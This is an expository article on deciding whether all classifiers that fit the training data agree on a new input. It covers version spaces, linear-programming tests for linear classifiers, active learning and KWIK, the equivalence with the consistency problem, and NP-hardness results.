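# Deciding whether any neural network that fits the data would disagree on a given input

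## What does it mean for training data to settle a network's answer on an input?

A classifier is a function that gives each input a label, such as "cat" or "not a cat". In supervised learning, a computer picks a classifier from a large family of candidates by fitting it to a training set, a finite list of inputs with their correct labels. A neural network with fixed wiring is one such family, and training adjusts its numerical weights until the outputs match the labels. Usually many weight settings reproduce every label in the training set. If all the resulting networks give the same answer on a new input, the data and the choice of family together have settled its label. Otherwise, the trained network's answer depends on something besides the data, such as the random starting weights.

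The computational difficulty of deciding which case holds for a given input depends heavily on the family. For linear classifiers, linear programming (a standard and fast optimisation method) gives the answer. For neural networks, the problem can be hard even when the network is small.

### The decision problem

The hypothesis class, F, is the set of functions under consideration. *Improving Generalization with Active Learning* (Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, 1994) derives such a class from a network's architecture, meaning everything that training does not change: the units, their connections and the formula each unit applies. The class contains every classifier that the architecture can produce with some choice of weights. Different weights can produce the same classifier, so two networks with different weights may agree on every input.

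Let S be a list of examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₘ, yₘ). A hypothesis h in F is data-consistent if h(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i. The version space, a term from Tom Mitchell's work on concept learning around 1980, contains all the data-consistent hypotheses:

V = {h in F : h(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every example in S}

The disagreement region contains the inputs on which at least two of them differ:

DIS(V) = {x : h(x) ≠ h′(x) for some h and h′ in V}

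Atlas, Cohn and colleagues defined the same set for neural networks in *Training Connectionist Networks with Queries and Selective Sampling* and called it the region of uncertainty. The notation DIS comes from later learning theory, such as Hanneke's *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015). Inputs inside the region are undetermined, and all others are settled. The decision problem is to determine, given S, F and x, whether two members of F that both fit the data differ on x.

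With two possible labels, networks in F that fit S can disagree on x exactly when F can fit S with x added as a positive example and can also fit S with x added as a negative one. Checking each label is a case of the consistency problem (given labelled examples, does any hypothesis in the class fit them all?). *Version Spaces Without Boundary Sets* (Hirsh, Mishra and Pitt, 1997) used this link to extend version-space methods to more classes. A trained network that fits S already completes the check for the label it gives x. It also shows that the version space is not empty. If it were empty, every input would count as settled only because there would be no networks to disagree.

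For example, let F be the set of threshold classifiers on a line, where the classifier with threshold t answers "positive" at t and above and "negative" below. Suppose the training set has negatives at 0 and 2 and positives at 5 and 7. A classifier fits this data if and only if t is greater than 2 and at most 5. Every classifier that fits labels 1 negative and 6 positive. At 3.5, the classifier with t = 3 answers "positive" and the one with t = 4 answers "negative", so 3.5 is undetermined. The disagreement region is everything strictly between 2 and 5.

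The region's size limits how wrong a fitting classifier can be. If the correct rule is itself a threshold, it belongs to the version space, and any other fitting threshold can differ from it only between 2 and 5. If new inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 10, no fitting threshold misclassifies more than 30% of them. Cohn and colleagues show more generally that the error rate of a hypothesis that fits the data cannot exceed the probability that a random input lands in the region.

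Whether the data settle an answer depends on F. Suppose F instead consists of intervals, with "positive" between two endpoints and "negative" outside. The input 8, which every fitting threshold labels positive, is now undetermined, since an interval that covers 5 and 7 may end at 7.5 or at 9. If F allows unions of two intervals, 1 and 6 become undetermined as well. A settled answer can also be wrong. If the true rule were "positive from 5 to 8", every fitting threshold would wrongly label 9 positive.

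### Evidence for each answer

Suppose a trained network labels x positive. A disagreeing network is another data-consistent member of the class that labels x negative, and one is enough to prove x undetermined. Anyone who has its weights can check it by running it on the m training inputs and on x, however it was found. Calling x settled is a claim about every data-consistent network in the class, and there are usually infinitely many. It therefore requires a proof of agreement, which is a checkable argument that the stated class contains no disagreeing network.

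A trained network can be confident about an input even when the training data don't settle the answer. Cohn and colleagues tried treating outputs between 0.1 and 0.9 as uncertain, on a task where the positive examples filled two separate triangles. In one run, the first random sample contained no positives from the right-hand triangle, and the network confidently labelled that whole area negative. Because they requested labels only where the network's output was uncertain, it still had not found the second triangle after ten rounds.

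Comparing several networks is better, though it has the same weakness. Cohn and colleagues trained two networks on the same examples, while also pushing one to label as few inputs as possible positive and the other to label as many as possible positive. They then took the inputs on which the two networks differed. Atlas and colleagues acknowledge that this method captures only a subset of the true region.

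Liu, Chiotellis and colleagues (2020), in *Effective Version Space Reduction for Convolutional Neural Networks*, sampled more widely by training 20 image classifiers from scratch on the same labelled images. On some images, all 20 agreed on the wrong label. This wrong agreement shrank as the researchers added randomly chosen labelled images, but much more slowly on some datasets than on others. Liu and colleagues also note that neural networks can fit an arbitrary labelling of the whole image pool. If that holds for the architectures they used, then for each pool image that the 20 classifiers all got wrong, there is a network that fits the same training labels and gets the image right. The training labels would then leave the answer on that image undetermined, even though none of the 20 training runs produced a network that disagreed.

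### Searching a smaller set or a larger one

Since nobody can list the version space of a neural network, practical methods work with something easier in its place. An inner restriction is a smaller class: networks with most weights frozen, say, or only those networks that a particular training procedure reaches. An outer relaxation is a larger and simpler set that contains the version space, possibly along with hypotheses that do not fit the data. If A is the set of data-consistent hypotheses in the smaller class and B is the relaxation, then A lies inside V and V inside B, and the disagreement regions nest in the same order:

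DIS(A) ⊆ DIS(V) ⊆ DIS(B)

In the threshold example, allowing only whole-number thresholds is an inner restriction that leaves 3, 4 and 5. Ignoring the training example at 5 is an outer relaxation that allows thresholds up to 7.

| Thresholds searched | Input 1 | Input 2.5 | Input 3.5 | Input 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The version space (above 2, up to 5) | agree | split | split | agree |
| Inner restriction (3, 4 and 5) | agree | agree | split | agree |
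| Outer relaxation (above 2, up to 7) | agree | split | split | split |

The split at 3.5 in the inner row is real, because both thresholds fit the data. The agreement at 2.5 in the same row occurs only because the restriction leaves out thresholds such as t = 2.2, which would have given a different answer. In the outer row, the agreement at 1 proves that the answer there is settled, but the split at 6 is spurious, since it relies on thresholds such as 6.5 that get the example at 5 wrong. So an inner restriction can certify only "undetermined" and an outer relaxation only "settled". If the inner search finds agreement on an input and the outer one finds a split, neither shows whether the answer is settled.

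Cohn and colleagues faced a similar trade-off when they considered approximating the region of inputs itself from inside or from outside. They expected both approximations to get worse as the class grows more complex. The outer one would expand to cover nearly the whole input space, and the inner one would shrink to a small part of the true region.

### Who wants the answer

This question has been of interest longest in active learning, where the learner chooses which inputs to have labelled, often because labels are expensive. The label of a settled input gives no information about which hypothesis in the class is correct. In the threshold example, labelling 1 or 6 leaves the version space unchanged, while labelling 3.5 cuts it in half. Selective sampling, the method of Cohn and colleagues, requests labels only inside the disagreement region. *The Cost of Replicability in Active Learning*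 (Hira, Kau and Sorrell, 2024) describes how many labels this can save when the class is finite and contains the correct rule. To reach error rate ε, a learner with randomly chosen examples needs a number of labels that grows like 1/ε. With selective sampling, the number grows like log(1/ε), up to smaller factors, so long as disagreement among nearly correct hypotheses is not too widespread.

Rough answers are good enough for active learning, because a mistake about the region mainly makes the learner somewhat less efficient. Cohn and colleagues used their two-network approximation to select training examples for predicting whether an electrical power system was secure. Networks trained on 500 random examples plus 2,000 selected ones had an error of 4.21%, compared with 4.82% for networks trained on 2,500 random examples.

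*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines the KWIK framework, in which an adversary picks the inputs one at a time and the learner must either predict accurately or answer "I don't know". After an "I don't know", the learner observes the correct output, possibly with noise. A single inaccurate prediction fails the whole run, and the learner may fail only with a small, preset probability. The number of "I don't know" answers must also stay under a fixed bound. In one example, an agent pays for each road it travels, and the price is a weighted sum of three features with unknown weights. Suppose it has paid 3 for a road with features (1, 1, 1) and 1 for a road with features (1, 0, 0). Subtraction then gives a price of 2 for (0, 1, 1), for any weights that fit both prices. The two prices don't determine the price of (0, 0, 1), so the agent should answer "I don't know" for that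 road.

For a finite class and noise-free labels, Li and colleagues give an algorithm that solves the decision problem by brute force. It keeps a full list of the hypotheses consistent with the data and predicts when they all agree. Otherwise it answers "I don't know" and removes the hypotheses that the correct label contradicts. Each "I don't know" removes at least one hypothesis, so a class of size |F| produces at most |F| − 1 of them. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum show in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* that a class of intervals from 0 to a whole number, closely related to the thresholds above, reaches this bound in the worst case, when an adversary keeps choosing inputs whose label eliminates just one hypothesis. With about a million hypotheses, the learner may have to say "I don't know" about a million times, but only roughly 1,450 times if it is allowed one mistake.

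KWIK also assumes that the correct function belongs to the class. Without that assumption, the functions in the class that fit the data can all give the same wrong answer, as the thresholds do at 9.

Alignment researchers want to know whether the training data settle an answer because a system may have only the labels from which to learn what its operators want. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) lists "inductive ambiguity identification" as the first of eight research problems. The aim is to train systems that detect and report inputs whose classification is "highly under-determined from the training data". The problem also includes cases where the data are insufficient to specify the correct reward function, which scores outcomes for a system to pursue. In those cases, the input is a possible outcome and the label records whether the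 operators want it. The input is undetermined if two goals fit all the feedback so far but imply different labels for it.

Taylor and colleagues illustrate this with an old parable about an army network trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. Every Soviet tank in the training photographs stood in sunshine and every American one under cloud, so the network learned to classify the photographs by brightness. Classifying by tank type fits the same photographs, but the two rules give different answers for an American tank on a sunny day. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a talk on the same agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor and colleagues worked, describes the behavior they hoped for. The classifier would report that the case is ambiguous, and a human would supply the label.

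Under the strict definition, a single disagreeing network makes an input undetermined, however contrived that network is. Cohn and colleagues pointed out that near the edge of the undetermined region, only a very few weight settings may disagree. A system that consulted a human on every undetermined input might therefore do so almost constantly. But Taylor and colleagues consider guarantees as strong as zero significant mistakes after some period, and the strict definition suits those because a proof of agreement covers the contrived networks too. They reported that efficient KWIK algorithms existed only for simple classes, such as small finite sets and low-dimensional linear functions, and named neural networks as a direction for further work.

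### ReLU networks and the vocabulary of hardness

The networks in most of the relevant hardness results use the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A network with one hidden layer of k such units computes

f(x) = c + a₁·max(0, w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₖ·max(0, wₖ·x + bₖ)

and labels x by the sign of f(x). Fixing k and letting all the other numbers vary gives a hypothesis class of fixed size. Each unit is either off or linear, so f consists of linear pieces joined at the places where units switch.

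In complexity theory, a yes-or-no problem is in NP if every yes-answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in time polynomial in the length of the problem's description, and in coNP if every no-answer has one. Two networks that fit the data but give different answers on x certify that x is undetermined. If every undetermined x has such a pair whose weights have short descriptions, then deciding whether x is undetermined is in NP and deciding whether x is settled is in coNP.

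A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP translates quickly into it, so a fast method for it would yield a fast method for them all. Most researchers believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it. An NP-hard problem that is also in NP is called NP-complete. NP-hardness describes the worst case, so an NP-hard problem can still have many easy instances.

Weights are real numbers, however, and a real number may have no short exact description. For example, the equation z² = 2 has a real solution, but no fraction solves it. The complexity class ∃R (the existential theory of the reals) contains the problems that can be quickly translated into asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Fitting a network naturally takes this form, with the weights as unknowns, because weights in successive layers multiply one another. ∃R contains NP,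 and researchers believe it is strictly larger, so even a yes-answer to one of the hardest problems in ∃R probably has no short certificate that a computer can check quickly.

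## How is the question answered for linear classifiers?

A linear classifier has a list of weights w and a constant b. It labels an input x positive if w·x + b > 0 and negative if w·x + b < 0, where w·x is the sum of the coordinates of x, each multiplied by its weight. The boundary is a line in the plane and a hyperplane, its flat counterpart, in higher dimensions. Fitting a linear classifier is much easier than fitting a neural network because the unknown weights never multiply one another. Each training example therefore gives one linear inequality in w and b, and linear programming can solve the resulting system.

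### The test

Testing an input x takes two searches. The first adds x to the training set as a positive example and looks for a hyperplane with all the positives on one side and all the negatives on the other. The second does the same with x as a negative example. If both searches succeed, x is undetermined. If only one succeeds, x is settled and has the label used in that search. If both fail, no linear classifier fits the original training data.

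The first search looks for any w and b that satisfy these constraints:

w·xᵢ + b ≥ 1 for every positive training example xᵢ

w·xᵢ + b ≤ −1 for every negative training example xᵢ

w·x + b ≥ 1

The second search replaces the last line with w·x + b ≤ −1. The constraints use 1 and −1 because linear programs cannot handle strict inequalities such as "greater than 0". They still allow every boundary that separates the points. If a hyperplane separates finitely many points, every value w·xᵢ + b differs from zero by at least some fixed positive amount, and dividing w and b by that amount satisfies the constraints without moving the boundary.

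With d input coordinates and m training examples, each program has d + 1 unknowns and m + 1 constraints. Leonid Khachiyan proved in 1979 that an algorithm can solve any linear program in time polynomial in the number of digits needed to write it down. *On the Complexity of Polyhedral Separability* treats it as obvious that separating two point sets by a hyperplane is a linear program and so takes polynomial time. Deciding whether x is settled requires solving two such programs, or one if a fitted classifier is already available.

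### A worked example

*Unanimous Voting using Support Vector Machines* (Smirnov, Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Nalbantov, 2004) illustrated the idea with eight training examples in the plane. The positives are (1, 0), (2, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 1). The negatives are their mirror images (−1, 0), (−2, 0), (−1, 1) and (−2, 1). The table gives the test result for three new inputs, with a solution to each program that has one.

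| New input | w·x + b with the input positive | w·x + b with the input negative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.5) | 2x₁ + 1 | 2x₁ − 1 | undetermined |
| (3, 0.5) | x₁ | no solution | settled, positive |
| (1.5, 5) | x₁ | 2x₁ − x₂ | undetermined |

The input (0, 0.5) lies midway between the two groups, and a vertical line can pass on either side of it. A tilted line can separate the two groups and put (1.5, 5) on the negative side, even though this input is directly above the positives and 4.7 units from the nearest negative. For example, the function 2x₁ − x₂ is at least 1 on all four positives, at most −2 on all four negatives, and −2 at (1.5, 5).

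Every line that fits the training data labels (3, 0.5) positive. To prove this, suppose some w and b fit the data but label (3, 0.5) negative. The point (1.5, 0.5) is the average of the four positives. It is also a weighted average of three points that are negative under this assumption, with weight 0.1875 on (−1, 0), 0.1875 on (−1, 1) and 0.625 on (3, 0.5). The value of w·x + b at a weighted average of points is the same weighted average of its values at those points. At (1.5, 0.5) it would therefore have to be at least 1, because of the positives, and at most −1, because of the negatives, which is impossible.

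This argument is a proof of agreement that anyone can check with a few multiplications, and a similar proof exists for every settled input. By a standard theorem, if no hyperplane separates two finite sets of points, then some weighted average of one set equals some weighted average of the other. A linear-programming solver can find the weights. Kirchberger's theorem, from 1903, implies that the proof needs at most d + 1 training examples in d dimensions. In the plane, that is three examples, which for (3, 0.5) can be (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The point halfway between (−1, 0) and (3, 0.5) is (1, 0.25), which lies on the segment between the two positives.

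By the same reasoning, an input is settled as positive exactly when a line segment from some average of the negatives to the input passes through some average of the positives. In the example, these inputs form a wedge that opens to the right from the segment between (1, 0) and (1, 1), and its upper edge rises half a unit for every unit to the right. At height 5, an input is settled as positive only if x₁ is at least 9.

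### Choosing which labels to request

The two programs make selective sampling, the active-learning method of Cohn and colleagues, exact for linear classifiers. For each new input, the learner solves them using the examples labelled so far and requests a label only if both have a solution. It doesn't need to store the version space. If some linear classifier labels every input correctly, skipping an input loses no information, because the labelled examples already determine its label.

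Suppose the learner starts with the eight examples above. It skips (3, 0.5) and requests a label for (0, 0.5). If the label is positive, then (0.5, 0.5) is settled too, because it lies halfway between (0, 0.5) and (1, 0.5), and (1, 0.5) is an average of two positives. The input (1.5, 5) remains undetermined, so the learner would still request its label.

How many labels the learner requests depends on how few examples are enough to define the version space. In the worked example, four are enough: (1, 0), (1, 1), (−1, 0) and (−1, 1). Any line that separates these also classifies the outer four correctly. Wiener, Hanneke and El-Yaniv (2014), in *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning*, call such a smallest subset the version space compression set. They prove that the number of labels requested is at least the size of the largest compression set that arises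 during learning and, with high probability, exceeds it only by logarithmic factors. Hanneke uses the same quantity to bound the size of the disagreement region, which is the probability that a new input is undetermined. After m random examples, this probability is, with high confidence, at most a constant times the size of the largest compression set so far divided by m, plus a small term for the confidence level.

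The savings shrink as the number of dimensions grows. Wiener and colleagues cite a result for linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin, with inputs spread evenly over a sphere in k dimensions. It implies that the classifiers with error rate at most r disagree on a region of probability at most 4π√k times r. In 100 dimensions, the classifiers that are wrong on at most 0.1% of inputs could disagree on up to about 13% of inputs. Cohn and colleagues warn that with very many input dimensions, most of the input space may be uncertain even for simple classes.

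Cohn and colleagues had no exact test for neural networks, so they used the pair of networks described earlier, one biased towards negative labels and the other towards positive ones. To create the bias, they drew "background" points at random from the input distribution and labelled them all negative for the first network and all positive for the second. The networks also had to fit the real examples, so training alternated between the two kinds of point. The size of each background step was proportional to the network's error on the real example it had just seen, so the steps shrank as the fit improved. Ideally, each background step would be only infinitesimally smaller than the step on real data, but training would then take too long, so Cohn and colleagues settled on a factor of 0.75.

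The pair can miss undetermined inputs even if training reaches the two most extreme networks that fit the data, because a third network that fits could differ from both on an input where they agree. If one of the two fails to fit some example, they may also disagree on an input where all networks that fit the data agree. Cohn and colleagues considered this tolerable because the learner would then request more labels near the misfitted example, which usually repaired the fit.

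They tested the substitute on a linear task, a threshold function of 25 real-valued inputs. The error fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of examples when these were chosen at random, and almost exponentially when they were selected. According to the curves they fitted, the error after 150 examples is about 13% with random examples and about 4% with selected ones, so an inexact test can work well for choosing examples.

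### Support vector machines in place of linear programs

Smirnov and colleagues wanted reliable answers rather than fewer labels. Their classifier answers only when all the hyperplanes that fit the data agree, and otherwise abstains. To check this they used support vector machines, which look for a hyperplane that keeps both classes at a distance. Training minimises

½‖w‖² + C·(ξ₁ + … + ξₘ)

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and ξᵢ is the amount by which example i falls short of its constraint (w·xᵢ + b ≥ 1 or ≤ −1). The number C sets the price of falling short. If some hyperplane separates the data and C is large enough, the trained machine separates them too. A kernel, which is a formula for comparing two inputs, lets the machine find a hyperplane in a space of transformed coordinates, so the boundary can curve in the original ones.

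The algorithm trains three support vector machines: one on the data alone, one with x added as a positive example, and one with x added as a negative. It answers "positive" if the data can be fitted with x positive but not with x negative, and "negative" in the reverse case. The tests used seven datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection, including heart disease, hepatitis, sonar and breast cancer data. Each dataset was tested with two kernels and leave-one-out evaluation, which predicts each example's label from all the others. The algorithm answered in 40.7% (heart disease) to 85.0% (breast cancer) of cases, and every answer was correct. Ordinary support vector machines, which always answer, were right in 73.0% to 94.3% of cases.

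The 100% figure is weaker evidence than it looks because Smirnov and colleagues tuned the kernel settings and the value of C on the same leave-one-out runs that they reported. They chose the values that gave the highest coverage, meaning the share of cases answered, and had no fresh examples to test them on.

Leave-one-out evaluation also could not have penalised a bad choice of setting. If an example's recorded label is negative, the algorithm can wrongly answer "positive" only if the machine fails to fit the other examples together with this one as a negative, which is the full dataset. So if the machine fits the full dataset, none of the leave-one-out answers can be wrong, barring numerical quirks in the solver. A machine that doesn't fit it cannot give any right answers. Any setting that fits the full dataset therefore scores 100%, however it would do on new inputs, and the search could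 raise coverage without lowering measured accuracy.

Lowering C can raise coverage because, as Smirnov and colleagues say, it shrinks the version space. In the planar example, the functions 11x₁ − 20x₂ + 10 and x₁ both fit all eight training examples, but the first labels (−1, −0.1) positive and the second labels it negative, so the input is undetermined. Suppose C is 30, one of the values they used for this example, and (−1, −0.1) is added as a positive. The first function has an objective value of 260.5 because its weights are large. The function x₁ gets the new point wrong, but its objective value is only 60.5, so training will not return the first function. The machine can therefore fail to fit a label that some hyperplane does fit, and the algorithm then treats that label as impossible. With a finite C, the algorithm searches only some of the hyperplanes that fit the data, so its answers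 don't prove that all such hyperplanes agree.

This matters most for the radial-basis kernel, one of the two they used. With that kernel and an unlimited C, a machine can fit any labelling of distinct inputs. An exact test would therefore leave every new input undetermined, and all the coverage reported for this kernel, from 40.7% to 84.2%, comes from keeping C finite. The answers may still be good, since a finite C favours small weights, which often helps on new data, but the training labels alone would not determine them.

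### Noisy labels

Everything so far assumes that the training labels are correct. Smirnov and colleagues note that a wrong label can remove the correct hyperplane from the version space while leaving others in it. In the planar example, suppose the true boundary is the vertical line x₁ = 0 and (−0.5, 0.5) is mislabelled as positive. A line can still separate the data, but (−0.2, 0.5) is now wrongly settled as positive because it lies between the mislabelled point and the true positives.

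With more noise, usually no hyperplane fits the data, so both programs fail for every input. A natural remedy is to ask whether the hyperplanes with the fewest training errors agree on x. One could compute the fewest errors possible with x on the positive side and the fewest possible with x on the negative side. These hyperplanes disagree on x exactly when the two numbers are equal. However, the smaller number is the fewest errors that any hyperplane makes, which is NP-hard to compute.

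Johnson and Preparata, in *The Densest Hemisphere Problem*, proved this for the problem of finding the hemisphere that contains the most of n given points on a sphere. Finding the classifier with the fewest errors, among those with b = 0, becomes this problem when each negative example x is replaced by −x. A classifier is then right about an example exactly when the new point has a positive product with w, so the classifier with the fewest errors corresponds to the hemisphere containing the most points.

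Johnson and Preparata's proof starts from an NP-complete problem, maximum 2-satisfiability. Given a list of conditions such as "A is true or B is false", it asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies at least N of them. The proof gives each variable one coordinate of w, where a positive value means "true" and a negative one "false", and adds an extra coordinate w₀. Each condition becomes a point with 4 or −4 in the coordinates of its two variables and 1 in the extra coordinate. Many padding points ensure that any sufficiently full hemisphere has w₀ > 0 and every variable's coordinate at least w₀/4 in absolute value. If an assignment fails both halves of a condition, the product of w with that condition's point is at most −2w₀ + w₀, which is negative, so the point falls outside the hemisphere. Conversely, setting the variables' coordinates to 1 or −1 to match an assignment, and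 w₀ to 1.5, puts the point of every satisfied condition inside. A fast method for finding the fullest hemisphere would therefore also solve maximum 2-satisfiability quickly. The points use only the coordinates 0, ±1, −2 and ±4, so the problem is hard even with small whole numbers.

Accepting a nearly optimal hyperplane does not make the problem much easier. *Robust Trainability of Single Neurons* (Höffgen, Simon and Van Horn, 1994) shows that, under standard assumptions, no efficient method can always get within a constant factor of the minimum error. *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues, 2010) considers inputs made up of zeros and ones. It proves that finding a linear classifier that classifies 51% of the examples correctly is NP-hard, even when 99% of them fit a very simple rule that requires certain inputs to be 1 and certain others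 to be 0. Reaching 50% is trivial, because any hyperplane with all the points on one side, or its reverse, classifies at least half of them correctly. If some hyperplane fits all the examples, however, linear programming finds one in polynomial time.

These results all let the number of dimensions grow. For a fixed number d, exact algorithms take time proportional to nᵈ, where n is the number of examples. With 1,000 examples, nᵈ is a million in two dimensions and 10³⁰ in ten. *Hardness of High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Munteanu, Omlor and Phillips, 2026) gives evidence that no exact algorithm can be much faster. The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether any d + 1 of n points lie on a common hyperplane, which researchers conjecture takes about nᵈ steps. It replaces each point with a red copy and a blue copy, shifted slightly in opposite directions. A hyperplane through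 d + 1 of the original points then passes between the two copies of each, so one side has at least d + 1 more points of one color than of the other. If the shift is small enough, no hyperplane achieves this unless d + 1 of the original points lie on a common hyperplane. A much faster way to find the best linear classifier would therefore refute the conjecture.

The test still works if the number of wrong labels is known to be small. To allow for up to k errors, one can drop each possible set of k training examples in turn and run the two programs on the rest. The input is undetermined if each label is possible for at least one choice of dropped examples. This takes polynomial time for a fixed k, but the number of sets grows quickly with k. With 1,000 examples and k = 3, there are already about 166 million. *K-Version-Space Multi-Class Classification Based on K-Consistency Tests* (Smirnov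 and colleagues, 2010) points out more generally that two tests are enough to classify with the set of classifiers that make at most k errors, without representing the set itself. One test checks whether any classifier in the class makes at most k errors on the data, and the other checks whether any such classifier also gives x a particular label. If both tests are tractable for a class, so is classification by unanimous vote.

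## Why is the question as hard as fitting the data?

For a linear classifier, testing an input means fitting the training data twice, once with each possible label for that input. The same test works for any hypothesis class if we can tell whether the class fits a dataset. Conversely, a fast method for deciding whether an input's label is settled, and what the label is if so, gives a fast test of whether the class fits a dataset. *Version spaces and the consistency problem* (Hirsh, Mishra and Pitt, 2004) states that efficient reasoning with version spaces is possible exactly when there is an efficient algorithm for the consistency problem, which is deciding whether the class fits a dataset.

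### Boundary sets

The equivalence replaced an older way of working with version spaces. In 1982 Mitchell proposed storing a version space as two boundary sets. G contains the most general data-consistent hypotheses, and S contains the most specific ones. One hypothesis is more general than another if it labels positive every input that the other does and at least one more. When both sets exist, every data-consistent hypothesis lies between a member of S and a member of G. All data-consistent hypotheses therefore label an input positive if every member of S does, and negative if every member of G does.

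These sets can be very large even for simple classes. Suppose each input has 40 features, each either 0 or 1, and a hypothesis is a rule that requires some features to be 1 and others to be 0. The training set has one positive example, with all features equal to 1, and 20 negatives. The first negative has zeros only in features 1 and 2, the second only in features 3 and 4, and so on. A rule that accepts the positive example cannot require any feature to be 0. To reject a negative, it must require a 1 in at least one of the two features that are 0 in that negative. The most general rules therefore require a 1 in exactly one feature from each pair, so there are 2²⁰ of them, just over a million. Each additional pair of features, with its own negative example, doubles the number.

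In other cases a boundary set is infinite or does not exist. In the earlier threshold example, the classifiers that fit the data have thresholds above 2 and up to 5. The most specific has its threshold at 5, but there is no most general one, because for any threshold above 2 there is a lower one that is also above 2.

Hirsh and colleagues proposed keeping only the training examples and answering questions by running consistency tests on them. With the 40 features, such a test is easy. It forms the rule that requires every feature value shared by all the positives, then checks that this rule rejects every negative. If the rule accepts one, so does every other rule that accepts all the positives, because those rules make only some of the same requirements. Two such tests are enough to classify any new input, without listing the million rules in G. For example, an input with zeros only in features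 1 and 3 is undetermined, because two rules that fit the data disagree on it. The rule that requires the other 38 features to be 1 accepts it, and the rule that requires all 40 to be 1 rejects it.

The equivalence also made version-space methods efficient for new classes. Hirsh and colleagues list halfspaces (linear classifiers) and 1-decision lists, which check single features in a fixed order and return the label for the first check that applies.

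### Two reductions

The two-fit test proves one direction of the equivalence. It works for any hypothesis class because each fit searches for a hypothesis that matches the data and gives x the label being tried. The test takes two runs of a consistency solver, each on the training set plus one labelled example.

For the other direction, suppose an oracle (a procedure whose inner workings don't matter) takes an input and any sample that some hypothesis in F fits. If all the hypotheses in F that fit the sample agree on the input, it returns their shared label, "positive" or "negative". Otherwise it returns "undetermined". We can use the oracle to find out whether some hypothesis in F fits m labelled examples. We start with an empty sample and add the examples one at a time, running the oracle on each example's input before adding that example.

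Every hypothesis fits the empty sample. Now suppose some hypothesis fits the first i − 1 examples, and consider the oracle's answer for the next input, xᵢ:

- If the answer is the opposite of the given label yᵢ, no hypothesis fits the first i examples, so none fits all m, and the procedure stops.
- If the answer is yᵢ, every hypothesis that fits the earlier examples also fits this one.
- If the answer is "undetermined", some of those hypotheses label xᵢ positive and others negative, so at least one of them gives it the label yᵢ.

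In the last two cases, some hypothesis fits the first i examples, so the oracle can answer the next question. If the procedure reaches the end, F fits the whole dataset. The procedure needs at most m questions. The table shows a run for threshold classifiers, with an extra example at 6 that no threshold fitting the other examples labels correctly.

| Next example | Thresholds that fit the sample so far | Oracle's answer | Action |
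|---|---|---|---|
| 0, negative | all | undetermined | add it |
| 5, positive | above 0 | undetermined | add it |
| 7, positive | above 0, up to 5 | positive | add it |
| 2, negative | above 0, up to 5 | undetermined | add it |
| 6, negative | above 2, up to 5 | positive | stop: no threshold fits |

Stopping at 6 doesn't mean that the label of 6 is wrong. If the true threshold were 6.5, the mislabelled example would be the one at 5.

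Both reductions take little computation, so any proof that a class of networks is hard to fit to data also proves that it is hard to decide whether any network in the class that fits the data would disagree on a given input.

### What the answers must contain

The second reduction relies on the oracle returning the agreed label. If a class has only one hypothesis, every input is settled, so a method that returns only "settled" or "undetermined" could always answer "settled" and be right. Testing whether the class fits a dataset would still require computing the hypothesis's label for each example, which may be very hard.

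Given a neural network that fits the data, it is easy to run it on an input x, and if all fitting networks agree on x, the result is the agreed label. The remaining question is whether a fitting network that disagrees exists. A solver that takes the data, a fitting network and x, and returns a disagreeing network whenever there is one, can also be used to train networks. Training starts with any network and goes through the examples in order. When the current network gets an example wrong, the solver looks for a network that fits the earlier examples and disagrees with the current network on this one. If there is such a network, it replaces the current one. Otherwise, no network in the class fits the data.

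If the solver returns only "yes" or "no", this procedure cannot continue past the first "yes", because the next question requires a network that the solver has not provided. The equivalence therefore does not show whether the yes-or-no question is still hard for someone who already has a fitting network.

A yes-or-no answer can be much easier to compute than a hypothesis. Similarly, a computer can quickly test whether a large number is prime, but nobody knows a fast way for ordinary computers to factor one that isn't. *Is Efficient PAC Learning Possible with an Oracle* (Daskalakis and Golowich, 2024) constructs a hypothesis class for which a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether some hypothesis fits a dataset, but under standard assumptions no such algorithm can always find one that does.

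They also show that the yes-or-no answers are enough for learning. Their method computes each prediction from many consistency tests, without ever obtaining a hypothesis from the class. To choose a label for x, it starts from the dataset with x labelled one way, flips randomly chosen labels one at a time, and keeps testing whether the class still fits. It then does the same with x labelled the other way. Roughly, it favours the label for which the class keeps fitting for longer. These predictions are somewhat better than chance, and boosting, a standard technique, combines many of them into an accurate predictor.

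The guarantee for the yes-or-no version requires more training data. The number of examples grows roughly like d³, where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. With a routine that returns a fitting hypothesis, the number grows only like d. Daskalakis and Golowich leave open whether the yes-or-no version needs more examples.

### Algorithms that assume a fitting routine

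Later papers often assume a fitting routine is available and count how many times the algorithm calls it. *A general agnostic active learning algorithm* (Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni, 2007) uses this approach to extend selective sampling to noisy labels. Its routine takes two sets of labelled examples, A and B. The algorithm inferred the labels in A and requested those in B. The routine returns a hypothesis that fits all of A and makes as few errors as possible on B, or reports that no hypothesis fits A.

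For each new input, the algorithm calls the routine twice, once with the input added to A as a positive example and once as a negative one. If one of the resulting hypotheses makes far more errors than the other, the algorithm infers the label used for the better one. Otherwise, it requests the label. With high probability, the best hypothesis in the class agrees with every inferred label, while the requested labels may contain noise.

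The required gap between the two hypotheses' error rates is large at first and shrinks as data accumulate. Suppose the hypotheses are thresholds on a line, the algorithm has seen 10,000 examples, and the whole procedure is allowed a 5% chance of failure. If the better hypothesis is wrong on 5% of the examples, the formula that Dasgupta and colleagues give requires the other to be wrong on about 15% before the algorithm infers a label. Forcing a single label can raise the error rate that much, because a threshold that has to move far to the left mislabels every negative example it passes.

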